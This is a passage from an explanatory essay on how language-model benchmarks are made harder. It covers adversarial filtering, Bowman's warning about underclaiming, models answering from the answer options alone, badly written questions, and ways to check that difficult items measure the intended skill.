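How much the lost coverage matters depends on which models are being compared. If B and C had both mastered the seven skills, each model's score on the full test would be 70% plus 0.3 times its score on the other three skills. Both tests would then rank them the same way, so the filtered test would compare them fairly, although a score of 50% on it would not mean that a model understands half of what it reads. The filtered test is more likely to mislead when a new model differs a lot from the adversary, for example because it is much smaller, since the test no longer measures whether the new model has the skills that the adversary had.

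The main defence of filtering is that models answer some of the removed questions through shortcuts, which would inflate their scores. Bowman and Dahl accept that filtering can remove trivial artefacts, and one of their conditions for validity is that no system can reach near-human scores without the required skills. On SNLI, AFLite removed much of the advantage models could get from the second sentence alone, which gives the defence some support. The same filter can therefore make a test more valid by removing shortcuts and less valid by narrowing its coverage, so builders have to measure both effects.

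Bowman and Dahl would rather improve the tests directly, by having experts fill gaps that crowd workers leave, checking labels more thoroughly and adding more questions. This becomes expensive as models improve. Detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that even a simple set of 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

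### Understating what models can do

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers draw overly pessimistic conclusions from adversarial tests. If a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%, and similar models will also do badly. That score shows only that the model is imperfect. Human annotators often have reasonable disagreements, so even a good annotator would score 0% on a test made up of the cases where they differed from the majority. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

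Bowman's examples include a 2020 paper by Talmor and colleagues that cited Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation. People wrote Adversarial NLI's test pairs to make models fail, so the results could not show how often models handle negation correctly.

Old results can mislead in a similar way. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding distracting text to SQuAD passages fooled the reading systems of the time but not people. The best system's word-overlap score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the altered passages, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in current systems.

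Bowman thought such claims could do harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about its biases. People who underestimate current systems will also prepare badly for more capable ones. Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

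"Meaningless" is probably too strong a word for the scores of models that played no part in choosing the questions. Grok 2's 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam showed that those questions were hard for it, but not how it would do on unscreened expert questions.

### Can models answer without the question?

A hardened test can also contain shortcuts of its own. A common check is to hide the question and show the model only the answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions it had not trained on:

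| Benchmark | Chance level (%) | Accuracy from options alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about pictures | 10 | 51 |

After allowing for lucky guesses, about 19% of the answers on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro could be worked out from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options, like the ones added to MMLU-Pro, make this problem worse. SWAG's machine-written endings had the same weakness.

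These figures measure what a model can learn from the options alone if it trains on the same benchmark. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw just the options. Even a model that could use a shortcut may not do so when it can see the question.

On HellaSwag, however, models do well from the options alone, without special training. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* reports that about 68% of models' answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the question, and that all ten models in one comparison got the same 18% of items right without it. The models often repeated their wrong answers too, which they would not do if they had simply memorised the answer key. Many of the wrong endings are implausible in any context, such as one that recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Llama 3.2 1B also did better when the correct ending was the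 longest, getting 72% right compared with 59% when it was not.

WinoGrande does much better on this check. Gemma 3 12B scored 58.9% with the full question and 49.8% without it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because the options are single words, which contain few clues, and not because of AFLite.

A model that scores well without seeing the question may be using common sense rather than a shortcut. One wrong ending that Zellers and colleagues chose as an example from HellaSwag tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. A reader with common sense can reject that without seeing the question.

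Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read what models wrote while answering from the options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% right this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. Models often tried to work out the missing question. Their guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU when they answered correctly, compared with 9% and 13% when they answered wrongly. This is only moderate evidence that the models were using relevant knowledge, because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

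Other successes were clearly shortcuts. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

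*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) builds this distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks. The tool counts a shortcut only if models choose the right answer without seeing the question and also guess the question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models answered 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. The shortcut rate was 12% on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. So although a specially trained model can exploit patterns in MMLU-Pro's options, general models don't seem to use shallow shortcuts more often on it than on MMLU.

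### Are badly written questions harder?

*BenchMarker* also uses language models to check questions against 19 writing rules from education research, such as being clear, having exactly one best answer and offering plausible wrong options. The researchers checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and ran ten models on them. The models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the others. Scores also differed within individual benchmarks, at 45% and 57% on SuperGPQA and 86% and 89% on ARC. HellaSwag allowed no such comparison because every question in the sample broke at least two rules.

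Removing the badly written questions moved models by up to two places in the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less.

This does not prove that the bad writing caused the lower scores, since difficult material may be harder to write about clearly. Some of the rules are only conventions, such as listing numerical options in order, and even the best single judge agreed with human annotators on only 82% of its verdicts about writing. But if poor writing makes models fail, selecting questions that models fail will keep badly written questions more often than well-written ones, just as it keeps mislabeled questions more often than correctly labeled ones.

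Making a benchmark harder can also introduce new writing errors. According to the tool, the share of questions with implausible wrong options rises from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer rises from 10% to 22%. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The labelled answer is "zero", but one of the added wrong options is "does not change", so a model that chooses it loses the point despite being right. The 22% may include false alarms, since human experts had already removed nearly 2,000 such options.

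### Other irrelevant sources of difficulty

Obscure facts can make a reasoning test harder without requiring more reasoning. The KLEAR team's harder Korean exam questions, for example, needed outside knowledge much more often when the researchers left out the list of required facts. Whether this is a flaw depends on the test's purpose, since obscure facts are relevant to a test of specialist knowledge.

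Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, argue that MMLU mainly tests factual recall, not reasoning. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of its 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 open models. They then tried to predict that difficulty from the wording:

| Information used for the prediction | Variation in difficulty explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of words in the question | 0.6 |
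| Nine features of the question's text | 3.3 |
| Features of the answer options | 6.8 |
| Question and option features together | 8.1 |
| Subject alone | 13.5 |

In MMLU, the answer options predicted difficulty better than the question text did. Questions tended to be harder when the best wrong option closely resembled the right answer, which may be a fair way to test precise knowledge. A language model's numerical representations of the whole item explained only 12.7% of the variation in difficulty, so an automatic check of the wording can't show why most MMLU questions are hard.

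The evidence that MMLU mixes two separate abilities is weaker than the paper suggests. Paquin and Jain compared science and mathematics questions with all the others and found a correlation of 0.965 between models' abilities on the two groups. The abilities are statistically distinguishable, but models that are good at one are nearly always good at the other. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups also don't separate reasoning from recall very well. College biology counts as science but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic is in the other group.

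They also found that the 50 best models overall included only 39 of the 50 best at science and mathematics. Someone who used the overall score to choose a model for scientific work could therefore choose badly. But the mismatch was about the same when they grouped subjects at random, so it doesn't show that science questions test a different ability.

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on HellaSwag, using 219 models. Features of the opening text had the same relationship to difficulty in video captions and WikiHow passages, but features of the endings had a different relationship to difficulty in each. This is consistent with the other evidence that the endings themselves affect difficulty, although it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from them.

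Trick wording can also make questions harder, as with the distracting text that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD. The text didn't fool people, so the drop in the models' scores exposed a real weakness. But the test measured how well models resisted distraction, and a low score didn't mean that they couldn't understand ordinary passages. Complicated wording also doesn't always make a question harder. MMLU questions with more negation were, if anything, slightly easier.

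Long inputs also make benchmarks harder. The HARDEN system added ceremonial clauses to a confidentiality agreement, which made the largest model tested fail most of the time. This failure matters to a company that wants a model to read contracts, but it would be an artefact in a test of legal knowledge. Length makes little difference on short questions like those in MMLU.

An awkward answer format can also lower scores. *BenchMarker* started from a standard prompt that asks for a dollar sign before the answer, but dropped this requirement because many models struggled with it and scored lower than usual. The paper does not report how much lower. A model that knows the answer but forgets the dollar sign has failed to follow an instruction, and a knowledge test shouldn't count that as missing knowledge.

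### Evidence that an item is hard for the right reason

A question is at least answerable if people with the intended skill can answer it. AdvScore builds on this by comparing skilled people with skilled models. Human reviewers can also check that trick questions are sound. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, pairs of annotators independently reviewed a sample of 150 questions, and both approved 149. But they had to assume that the source facts were correct, so they checked how the questions were built, not whether the labels were true.

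People can answer nearly all of HellaSwag's items, but models can answer many of them without reading the question. High human scores alone therefore don't show that a benchmark measures the intended skill. Builders also need to know how models succeed and fail.

We can check whether a harder benchmark still measures the intended skill by reading a model's wrong answers or by seeing which models fail each question. Better models should do better on a question that is difficult but sound, and Land and Bikel use this pattern to separate hard questions from wrong labels. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the correlation between models' results on one question and their scores on the rest of the test. This correlation was 0.84 for one MMLU question but near zero or negative for others, on which some models that did well overall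 did worse. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of questions with low correlations, but some remained despite expert review.

A low correlation can mean that a question is ambiguous, has the wrong answer key, or tests a skill that few other questions cover. If builders automatically removed every question with a low correlation, they could stop testing rare skills, which is the problem Bowman and Dahl describe. A high correlation doesn't prove that a question is good either, because stronger models may also be better at using shortcuts.

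Scores should also agree with other measures of the same skill, and more closely than with measures of different skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes these two requirements as the core of construct validity in its original formulation. Chandak and colleagues compared two measures of the same skill by having Qwen2.5-7B solve difficult MATH problems once with answer options and once without, using a program to check the free answers. The multiple-choice results agreed with the program's verdicts at only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In most of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer without the options.

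Removing the answer options made this test harder without dropping questions that models could already answer or adding machine-written wrong answers. This works only if each question is specific enough to answer without options and there is a way to grade the free answers. When a small language model graded them against the official answers, its grades agreed with the program's at 0.97.

The most direct evidence would come from models' performance on real tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark's reliability from how well it predicts a model's behaviour in use, and points out that a test can give the same score every time while missing much of the intended skill. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality by comparing models' scores with their behaviour on real-world tasks.

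Benchmark builders could do the same with a filtered reading test by running a varied group of models on the full pool, the filtered questions and real reading work, such as finding errors in reports. If scores on the full pool better predicted the quality of that work, the filter probably removed questions that tested important skills. If scores on the filtered questions predicted it better, the removed questions probably contained many shortcuts or added little information. Some of the models would need to differ from the adversary, because if they had all mastered the skills that were filtered out, their scores could not show what the test had lost.
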